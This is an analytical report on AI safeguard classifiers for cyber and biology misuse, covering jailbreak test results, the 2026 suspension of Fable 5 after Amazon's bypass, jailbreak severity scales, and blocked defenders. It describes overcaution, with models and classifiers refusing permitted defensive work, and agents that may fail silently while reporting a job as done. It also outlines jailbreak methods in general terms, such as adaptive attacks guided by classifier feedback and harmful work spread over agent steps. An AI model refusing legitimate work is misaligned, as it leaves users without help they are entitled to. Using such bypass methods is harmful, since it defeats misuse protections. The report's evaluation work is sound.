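| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

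The gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is over two hundredfold and could be larger, because $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. Differences between developers therefore seem to matter more than any difference between biology and cybersecurity. Timm and colleagues link the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences. They also warn that an attacker who fails against one model can try another, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's investment protects the public less if a comparably capable model is easy to break.

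### FAR.AI's results by domain

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in any domain, so their results can't show whether cybersecurity is harder to defend. The Grok results are more informative because they differ by domain. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, including cybersecurity, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. FAR.AI estimates that finding a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24, the lowest figure for that model in any domain.

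This fits the idea that biology is easier to protect, but SpaceXAI may instead have put more effort into biology, or a flaw in the grading could have hidden some biology jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues had language models judge the answers and compared their verdicts with human ones on 600 examples. The automatic graders missed 33 per cent of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4 per cent in cybersecurity.

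That difference is large enough to affect the count. If the graders missed a third of every biology jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent requirement. A cyber jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 85 per cent to qualify. The misses can't be so evenly spread, since ten biology jailbreaks qualified on Grok 4.3. The human check also included only about 60 successful biology answers. Still, some of the gap between Grok 4.5's biology and cyber results may come from grading errors.

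FAR.AI's cyber test is also limited because Timm and colleagues deliberately chose requests that are hard to present as legitimate, under headings such as malware, network intrusion and credential theft. This makes scoring cleaner, because any answer to such a request is plainly a failure. But it leaves out most of the requests that a system's owner and an intruder might both send, which are the ones that should make cybersecurity harder than biology. A classifier that recognises only blatant attacks can therefore do very well on this test.

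### Passing fixed attacks and failing against experts

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, yet the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round. The results differ partly because FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and didn't adjust them to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because these cost too much to run on this scale, but note that they can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

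Feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. If a jailbreak consisted of 27 yes-or-no choices and only one combination worked, an attacker without feedback would face about 134 million combinations and need about 67 million attempts on average. If each attempt revealed whether one particular choice was right, 27 attempts would be enough. Real feedback is much less precise, but the institute's researchers had a good deal of it because they could see the classifiers' labels and the monitor's reasoning.

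Even among fixed attacks, many could work without any appearing in a sample. If 0.3 per cent of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time. With 100 million combinations, that would be 300,000 working attacks. FAR.AI's result shows that working combinations are rare for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an adaptive attacker doesn't need them to be common.

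The two groups also tested their jailbreaks on different kinds of tasks. FAR.AI sent a single message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and graded the written reply. The institute's jailbreaks also worked in long agent tasks, where harmful work can be spread over many steps that each look like normal security work. A classifier that stops a blatantly harmful question in a chat may miss harmful work spread out in this way.

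Older models show the same pattern. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, but the institute had broken GPT-5.5 in six hours, and Anthropic's adaptive attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 more than half the time. Neither pair of results is directly comparable, because OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5's safeguards between the two tests, and Opus 4.8 may have been less strict about many of Anthropic's tasks because they were simple. Together, the results are still good reason to treat FAR.AI's test as a minimum standard that a model can meet without being secure, which is how Timm and colleagues intend it.

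The institute's results should carry more weight than FAR.AI's in judging how well cyber classifiers withstand a skilled and persistent attacker. FAR.AI's results are more relevant to people who copy methods from public forums and give up when those methods fail. Those people are far more numerous, so the protection that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol offer against them is valuable even if experts can get through.

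### GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the same monitor design as GPT-5.6. Before launch, OpenAI retried cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports and tested systematic variations on known attacks. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. Searches for new techniques did find jailbreaks that obtained help with exploit development, and OpenAI says it has put defences in place against them. One part of this effort took an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent hours, counting only the computing used to run Astra.

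Four private firms also attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak qualified only if it unlocked something the policy forbids and left the model able to do the work. OpenAI measured this ability with ExploitBench for cybersecurity. In the GPT-5.6 tests, a jailbreak could first qualify by getting prohibited answers to several examples, and OpenAI then used longer benchmarks to help judge how serious it was. Astra's result looks better than GPT-5.6's, but the change in criteria may explain some of the difference.

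OpenAI's section on Astra's jailbreak testing lists no round by the UK institute. This is a significant gap because the institute had beaten the previous model's cyber safeguards every time. Until testers with a similar record and similar access have attacked Astra, its better results don't show that OpenAI has solved the problem the institute exposed.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports another gain: Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits this to new ways of training the model, so the result is evidence about refusals, not classifiers. It also shows why OpenAI keeps the classifiers. If an attacker's tries were independent, a model that refused 91.5 per cent of them would have about an even chance of complying at least once in eight tries. Assuming independence exaggerates the danger, because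 a model that has refused a request may keep refusing it, but a persistent attacker can still try more than once.

In SecureBio's test, Astra's biology safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also blocked 4.7 per cent of the benign requests, up from 1 per cent. OpenAI thus caught more misuse in biology partly by refusing requests more readily, as Anthropic had in cybersecurity with Fable 5.

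For Fable 5.1, also released in September, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This differs from finding no universal jailbreak, and it doesn't establish whether the new safeguards are stronger than Fable 5's. Fable 5.1 also lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some answers that would have counted as a bypass in June are now allowed. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model is better at hacking, but it reduced the number of unintended blocks. The classifiers still intervene more readily than those on Opus 5, so the Fable models' results can't replace tests of Opus 5.

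### What a fair comparison with biology would need

The existing results don't show whether cyber safeguards are easier to break than biology safeguards. The UK institute took six hours to find its GPT-5.5 jailbreak, and Anthropic's red-teamers took an average of 27 hours to find four universal jailbreaks of its older weapons classifiers. But the two groups attacked different companies' systems, had different information, and had to satisfy different rules.

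A fair test would use one model and give equally skilled teams the same time and computing power in each domain. The teams would need specialists in both subjects, since someone who knows little biology may not realise that an answer is useless. Testers would record how long each jailbreak took to find, and keep searching after the developer had fixed the first one. One jailbreak in each domain would prove very little. If the true averages were six and 27 hours, and discoveries came at random at a steady rate, testers would need about eight independent discoveries per domain for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference statistically.

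The biology team also needs the same access as the cyber team, including the policy and the classifiers' labels if the cyber team can see them. It would be even better to repeat the test with ordinary accounts, because the difference between the two runs would show how much the privileged information helped. That would make it easier to interpret the institute's results for GPT-5.6, which come only from testers who had that information.

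Both teams also need the same definition of success. Testers could require a jailbreak to work on a fixed share of the prohibited tasks, with the model performing at least half as well as it does with blocking turned off. The tasks should involve comparable amounts of work, since results from single biology questions would be hard to compare with results from long cyber agent sessions. Grading will be harder in biology, because a computer can check whether an exploit runs, but a biology answer needs a marking scheme or a laboratory. In each domain, testers would also have to correct for the successes that their graders miss.

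Finally, the developer would have to set the classifiers to block the same share of legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones in each domain, not just the same share of all traffic. Otherwise, one domain's classifier could look stronger only because its threshold for blocking was lower.

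## When does getting past a cyber classifier count as a failure?

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night the US government had forced it off the market because researchers had got past its cyber safeguards. The company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection, according to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening and Friday morning, Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud service, told the officials that its researchers had found a bypass.

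On Friday 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that after the call the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models. At 5.21 that afternoon Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

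The two sides give different accounts of that last day. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, wrote that the government acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes and no earlier hint of a national security concern. But Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

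Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic has agreed to look for security risks in the models and to tell the government about malicious activity, according to a letter described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

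### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Amazon has not published its report and says it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments. The fullest account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic sent it to her. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security issues, but the researchers got it to repair the flaws and, after several manual steps, had scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass.

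Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from the night of the order, mentions only the discovery of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be the same thing as Moussouris's test scripts. A good way to test a patch is to attack the program before and after applying it, so a script written for that test can also give an attacker a starting point.

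Anthropic mainly argues that the bypass gave nobody anything new, since weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who takes Anthropic's side. He says Amazon got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write a demonstration, but not to do what he thinks Mythos is really good at, which is searching a huge program for hours and then writing complete chains of exploits. He also defends Amazon's testing as a normal duty for a company that hosts the model.

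Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter that Stamos organised against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories use other models at work, so they are well placed to judge what those models can do. But Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is weak evidence about what the researchers found.

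The government's technical reasoning is harder to assess. Officials reportedly concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Financial Express relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic says officials never raised it with the company. On 16 June, Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter, which Anthropic says gave no details of the security concern. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

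Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted its order.

The most important gap in the public record is whether Amazon's researchers tried anything more dangerous. Stamos says at one point that they weren't able to get Mythos's most valuable abilities, and at another only that Amazon doesn't claim to have got them. Anthropic is right to call the bypass narrow if the researchers tried and the classifiers stopped them. But if they reported the first thing that worked, their report doesn't show how far the technique could go.

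### A bypass without harm

A classifier can fail by letting through a request it should block under its policy, or by letting an attacker obtain something useful that they could not have got elsewhere. With the early chemical-weapons classifiers, these failures usually happened together, because the policy blocked little that honest people wanted. Fable 5's cyber classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so someone can get past them without gaining anything dangerous.

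Suppose a weapons policy blocks 100 kinds of request, of which 95 are dangerous, and a cyber policy blocks 1,000 kinds, of which 95 are dangerous. A bypass that unlocks one kind at random will unlock something dangerous 95 per cent of the time under the weapons policy and 9.5 per cent under the cyber policy. Real bypasses aren't random, and the harmless requests are probably easier to unlock because they lie closest to the classifier's blocking threshold. Most successful bypasses of a classifier that blocks a wide margin of harmless requests may therefore be harmless.

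This makes the number of reported jailbreaks a misleading measure of safety. A developer that widens its safety margin may receive more reports even though fewer dangerous requests get through, while one that never blocked the activity receives none. If a government withdraws models over any bypass, developers have a reason to prohibit less in their policies, because a request the model already allows can't count as a bypass.

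Sacks's argument still has some force. Anthropic justified releasing Fable 5 by saying that its safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and Amazon got past those safeguards within days. Even a harmless bypass is a reason to test whether the same technique works on more harmful requests, but the government ordered the withdrawal before Anthropic had finished examining the report.

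The same dispute could arise in biology when the policy is broad. In its first days, Fable 5 refused to describe a cell membrane, so a jailbreak that obtained the description would have defeated the biology classifier without causing harm. The problem is worse in cybersecurity because even a carefully written policy blocks tasks that professionals do every day.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, for deciding how serious a bypass is. It runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four factors:

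- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Output that is often wrong earns a lower score, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out what works.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and types of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
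- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it afterwards, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

The same output can therefore get different ratings on the scale at different times. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that uncovered the flaw would have been rated more serious in December 2021 but would be CJS-0 today.

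By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass gave no capability gain, so it would be rated CJS-0. If a reviewer found even a small gain, the other factors would count too, including discoverability, which changed within days. On the Thursday before the order, the technique was a confidential finding, which scores low. By the following Monday, Moussouris had described it publicly. Public techniques get the highest discoverability score, so the dispute over the bypass's severity could have raised its rating.

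### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar framework. Tom's Hardware called it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum keeps the four factors, renames three of them, and scores each from 0 to 3.

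| Factor in the Forum's version | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
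| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The biggest change is in how the scores combine. Under simple addition, a famous trick that barely helps an attacker could score 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three measures, a total of 10. A technique that restores a model's full hacking ability across many kinds of attack, but that only a well-funded expert team could find and use, would score 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6. The Forum avoids ranking the trick higher by using capability gain to set both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating, according to Tom's Hardware.

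The Forum also defines the highest capability gain differently. Anthropic's draft gives its top score to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, whereas the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A developer can make this comparison by running both on the same benchmark, as OpenAI did for its best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders usually can't, because they have no access to the model without safeguards.

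The Forum gives a jailbreak its top score for scope if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack. Earlier tests' standards for a universal jailbreak were much harder to meet, because they required success on most of a list of requests.

A zero doesn't mean a developer should ignore the jailbreak. The Forum says the usual policies and security ratings should cover such cases. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

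### Can the scales be trusted?

Some form of triage is clearly useful, because expert testers kept finding new cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and a developer that treats them all alike may spend its time on harmless ones. Anthropic says it will start work on countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports at all hours. An agreed severity scale could also restrain governments. Officials would have had to justify June's order under such a scale by saying what the bypass gave attackers that other models did not, and outside experts could have checked that claim.

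But the companies that write the scale also have an interest in the scores. Anthropic judged the June bypass minor while the order was keeping its best models off the market. Amazon, which reported the bypass, is helping Anthropic draft the scale. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* describes Amazon as both Anthropic's largest investor and a competitor. Anthropic's rule that reviewers may raise but not lower a provisional rating offers limited protection, because a biased reviewer can find no capability gain at the start. Government testers could do the scoring instead, since Anthropic has promised them early access to its most capable models and safeguards.

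Even an impartial reviewer may need a long time to establish the capability gain, because a single weaker model that does the same work as easily would disprove it, and the reviewer has to rule out every available model and tool. The comparison must also cover effort. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a certain flaw in 80 per cent of attempts and a weaker model finds it in 4 per cent. In 50 attempts, the weaker model has an 87 per cent chance of finding the flaw at least once, so a reviewer could truthfully report that it can find the flaw. Yet an attacker using the weaker model would need 25 attempts on average instead of 1.25. Anthropic doesn't report how often the weaker models found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, or how much guidance they had.

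Small gains can also add up within one attack. If an attack has ten independent steps, and a jailbreak raises the chance of completing each one from 70 to 80 per cent, the chance of completing all ten rises from 2.8 to 10.7 per cent. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise a rating when a jailbreak combines dangerously with other known ones, but only if they notice the combination. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* warns that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields. But its example, the suspension of Fable 5, shows how a government reacted, not that anyone was harmed.

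Measuring each jailbreak against a baseline of the tools available at the time hides gains that build up slowly. If each of five successive jailbreaks makes attackers 20 per cent more capable than they would be with those tools, and each gain becomes widely available before the next jailbreak, attackers end up about 2.5 times as capable, even though reviewers would have recorded only small gains. The baseline also depends on the least careful developers, because a model that anyone can jailbreak for a few dollars is, in practice, an available tool. This baseline is the right one for deciding which bypass to fix first, but a poor guide to whether hacking with AI is becoming more dangerous overall.

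Neither scale measures what defenders lose when a developer closes a bypass. The Frontier Model Forum itself wrote in February 2026 that companies must weigh how their models benefit defenders, because many cyber capabilities are dual use. Moussouris warned in June that no one could block the behaviour in Amazon's report without making the model worse at fixing bugs. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that blocking it did have this effect. Anthropic says it accepted more false alarms to close a bypass that had given attackers nothing new.

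## What do cyber classifiers cost legitimate users?

### What the published figures count

Anthropic did not say how many more false alarms its new classifier raises during routine coding and debugging, so a programmer could face one extra interruption a day or one a month.

One broader figure comes from Fable 5's launch in June. CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions include a fallback to Opus 4.8. A session counts if a single request triggers a fallback on any subject the classifiers cover. Those subjects are cybersecurity, chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and biology, where Fable 5 at first turned away almost every question. The figure also includes any attackers whom the classifiers rightly stopped.

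Anthropic's figure of below 5 per cent counts sessions across all users, so nobody can convert it into a false positive rate for security work. If each request had an independent 0.25 per cent chance of triggering a fallback, about 5 per cent of 20-request sessions would contain one. But if security work is a small enough part of all traffic, the classifiers could interrupt every security session and the total would still be below 5 per cent. SecurityBrief UK quotes a practitioner who read the figure as a 5 per cent false positive rate and saw significantly more blocks than that when testing legitimate security prompts. That observation and Anthropic's figure can both be right.

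The estimate is also out of date, because Anthropic made the cyber classifier stricter three weeks later and the biology classifier looser in August. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company adjusted its interventions again for Fable 5.1 in September.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity, but it doesn't give a baseline rate. Blocking could have risen from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of security requests, which few people would notice, or from 1 to 10 per cent, which would disrupt a working day. The blocked requests may come from attackers or defenders, since "potentially harmful" describes the activity, not the person. Anthropic estimates that Opus 5's classifiers would intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's, but it doesn't give a baseline rate either.

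The closest figure to a false positive rate for security work comes from Google DeepMind. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose flagged 6.7 per cent of short benign prompts that resembled attacks, but in a two-stage system the second stage might clear many of those flags.

### What practitioners ran into

Individual reports show what kinds of work the classifiers interrupt but not how often, because people post about blocked requests and not about those that go through.

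One of the earliest examples dates from April 2026, around the release of Opus 4.7. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control system git runs automatically. The tool blocked the request and suggested an older model. Intruders can also use scripts that run automatically, and Helton's post discusses how AI speeds up red-team work, so this may have been a borderline case rather than an absurd mistake.

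The blocks reported at Fable 5's launch are harder to excuse. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO Online that the system had sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* that Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. SecurityBrief UK's practitioner found that impact analysis and mentions of CVEs, the catalogue numbers of publicly known flaws, often triggered the fallback. Anthropic lists incident response and questions about historical vulnerabilities as benign, so by its own policy many of these blocks were errors, or at best part of the safety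 margin.

An anonymous researcher cited in Blasting News' *IA e cybersecurity* (2026) finds the models almost unusable for offensive research without verified access. Anthropic intends to block exploit development on Fable 5, so this difficulty comes from the policy, and a more accurate classifier would not reduce it. Giuseppe Cali, another researcher in the article, has no trouble with the restrictions because he uses AI only for the first stages of reverse engineering. Chris Thompson, chief executive of RemoteThreat, complains that the guardrails are inconsistent and can change from one day to the next. This is a separate problem, because teams cannot plan around rules that change unpredictably.

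The complaints continued after Anthropic loosened its cyber policy. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code in November for easy security improvements to their own project. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer had also wanted to know whether published attack code could be adapted to work against the company's services, and was told to use an older model, which also resisted. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) adds that Anthropic's usage policy does not prohibit security research on systems the user owns or operates. It also notes that this is one person's experience and that the engineer never names the Claude model involved.

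The most serious case was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. To reconstruct the attack, its staff had to give a model large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked these requests, according to the company's account, quoted by The Stack. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) says the company did not name the model it had tried first. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on deeplearning.ai, names Claude Opus and Fable.

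Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but says the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Running the model on the company's own machines also kept the attacker's data and any stolen credentials in-house, which might have been a reason to do so anyway.

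### A study of refused defenders

Campbell and colleagues' study of the student defence competition is the best available measurement of how often models refuse defenders' requests, although it measured refusals by 2024 models, not by separate classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6 per cent. Refusal rates varied more between tasks than between models. The last column gives Anthropic's July policy for similar work on Fable 5.

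| Task | Requests refused by the 2024 models | Anthropic's intention for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening (tightening a machine's settings) | 43.8% | Allow |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% | Allow reverse engineering, block modifying or debugging malware |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% | Depends mainly on whether other models can find the flaw |
| Incident response | 18.9% | Allow |
| Log analysis | 0% | Allow |

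The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2 per cent of the rest. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but the overall refusal rate of 12.2 per cent implies that the first group was only about 5 per cent of requests and the second was everything else, so the groups probably differed in task as well as wording. Keywords alone predicted refusal poorly. A predictor that used only attack terms and claims of authorisation had an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning reached 0.83. The models seem to have learned to treat a broad range of requests as suspicious, including much defensive work.

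Campbell and colleagues treat their refusal rates, including the 12.2 per cent, as upper bounds. They detected refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, and this method found more refusals than human readers did. In a check of 200 answers, the search marked 100 as refusals and the readers marked 70. The two disagreed on 40 answers, so the search must have wrongly marked 35 answers as refusals and missed five real ones.

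A sample in which half the answers are marked is very unlikely to be a simple random draw from a set in which 12 per cent are. If the researchers drew equal numbers of marked and unmarked answers, the errors would roughly cancel out over the full set. About 100 of the 291 marked answers would not be refusals, but the method would have missed about 100 refusals among the 2,099 unmarked ones. The true rate would then be close to 12 per cent. It is less clear whether that figure includes vague, unhelpful answers as well as refusals. According to the paper, it does, but Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, writes that counting such answers would push it higher.

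Campbell and colleagues found no refusals for log analysis, which they attribute to how little the requests sounded like attacks. During the incident at Hugging Face, staff were also analysing logs, but theirs were full of live attack commands. The name of a task is therefore a poor guide to how often a classifier will block it, and a test with harmless logs would miss the problem that matters most during a real intrusion.

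### When a refusal makes systems less secure

A chemist who gets no answer from a chatbot loses time, but a defender may leave a flaw open while an attacker looks for it. *The safety penalty*, an essay from Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that attackers don't face the same problem. They don't need a jailbreak, since they can pick an open-weight model that doesn't refuse, or remove a model's safety training. Automation makes the defender's position worse. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, whereas a defensive agent may fail silently and report the job as done.

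A small model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose attackers take 30 days on average to find a certain flaw, with the same chance every day, and the owner takes one day to find and fix it. If the owner takes d days and attackers take a days on average, the chance that an attacker gets there first is:

1 − e^(−d/a)

With d = 1 and a = 30, the chance is about 3 per cent. If a classifier stretches the owner's work to three days, the chance rises to about 10 per cent, but if it also stretches the attackers' average to 90 days, the chance falls back to 3 per cent. The chance depends only on the ratio d/a, so a classifier improves security on balance when it slows attackers by a larger factor than it slows defenders. It does not slow attackers who already use an open-weight model.

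Cisco Talos also says that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, which weakens the rest of its case. Defenders lose little by switching to these models if they are nearly as good, and if they are much worse, a classifier that keeps attackers off the best model does hold attackers back. The argument works only if switching is harder for defenders than for attackers, and there are reasons to think it is. Buying the hardware can take months, most security teams lack the staff to run their own model, and few can switch in the middle of an intrusion. Hugging Face could because hosting such models is its business. Cisco Talos says the switch still delayed Hugging Face's response, but doesn't say by how much.

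How much attackers lose probably depends on their skill. Lawfare judges that open-weight models already speed up expert attackers' work but can't yet run a whole campaign on request. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* describes GLM-5.2 as on par with Mythos in benchmarks but doesn't name any, so Lawfare's assessment seems safer. If it is right, classifiers on the best models do little against experts, who can manage with weaker models, but deny valuable help to attackers who need the model to do nearly everything.

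### What defenders keep

Defenders whose requests are blocked can usually still get help from another model. Fable 5 redirects blocked requests to an older model, and OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable one. Lee's forensic work went to Opus 4.8, which could presumably do most of it.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, an independent test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 per cent of those diverted to it. The overall pass rate of 22.0 per cent implies that the safeguards diverted about 15 per cent of tasks, three times the ceiling Anthropic gave for sessions. The tasks were not specifically about security, and the diverted ones may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap of about five points is only a rough indication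 of the loss in performance.

The fallback helps much less with some security work, because Opus 4.8 also has cyber safeguards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80 per cent of a set of known vulnerabilities without safeguards and 1 per cent with them. Someone who wants to confirm that a known flaw affects their own system would probably get no further with Opus 4.8 than with Fable 5. The fallback therefore helps when the classifiers block ordinary defensive tasks by mistake, but does little for users whose legitimate work the policy is meant to block.

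The other reply is that a delay can favour defenders. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, had never found a bug in Linux before he used Mythos, and then he found many. In March 2026 he wrote to colleagues that they should not release the model yet, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*. Anthropic gave it first to selected defenders and makers of critical software, who could look for flaws before the public had access to it.

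This gave defenders a head start only because some of them had the model while attackers did not. Everyone who runs Linux benefits when its developers fix a bug, but none of those partners was going to review the product techtipsy's engineer was trying to secure. When only the owner maintains the code, blocking the owner delays the work of securing it. OpenAI also warns that the advantage its models now give defenders may narrow as offensive abilities improve. If so, delays now harm defenders more than later delays would.

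### The missing measurement

Judging whether a cyber classifier is worth using requires knowing what share of real defensive work it blocks, for each type of task. Testers could recruit security teams to record their work for a few weeks, including the logs, malware samples and attack code involved, and then run the same tasks through the guarded model. If the classifier blocks about 5 per cent of one type of task, around 460 independent tasks of that type would be enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. Testers would need more than that because tasks from the same team resemble each other.

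For each task they should record whether the best model answered, the fallback answered, or neither did, and how much time the defender lost. Running the tasks again with the classifiers off would separate the classifiers' blocks from the model's own refusals. Experts who didn't know the outcome would judge whether the policy was meant to allow each task. Otherwise a block Anthropic intends, such as one on a penetration test, would count the same as an unintended block on a log file. Linder and colleagues' framework could supply weights for an overall score, since it rates how much a task helps defenders and how often legitimate users need it.

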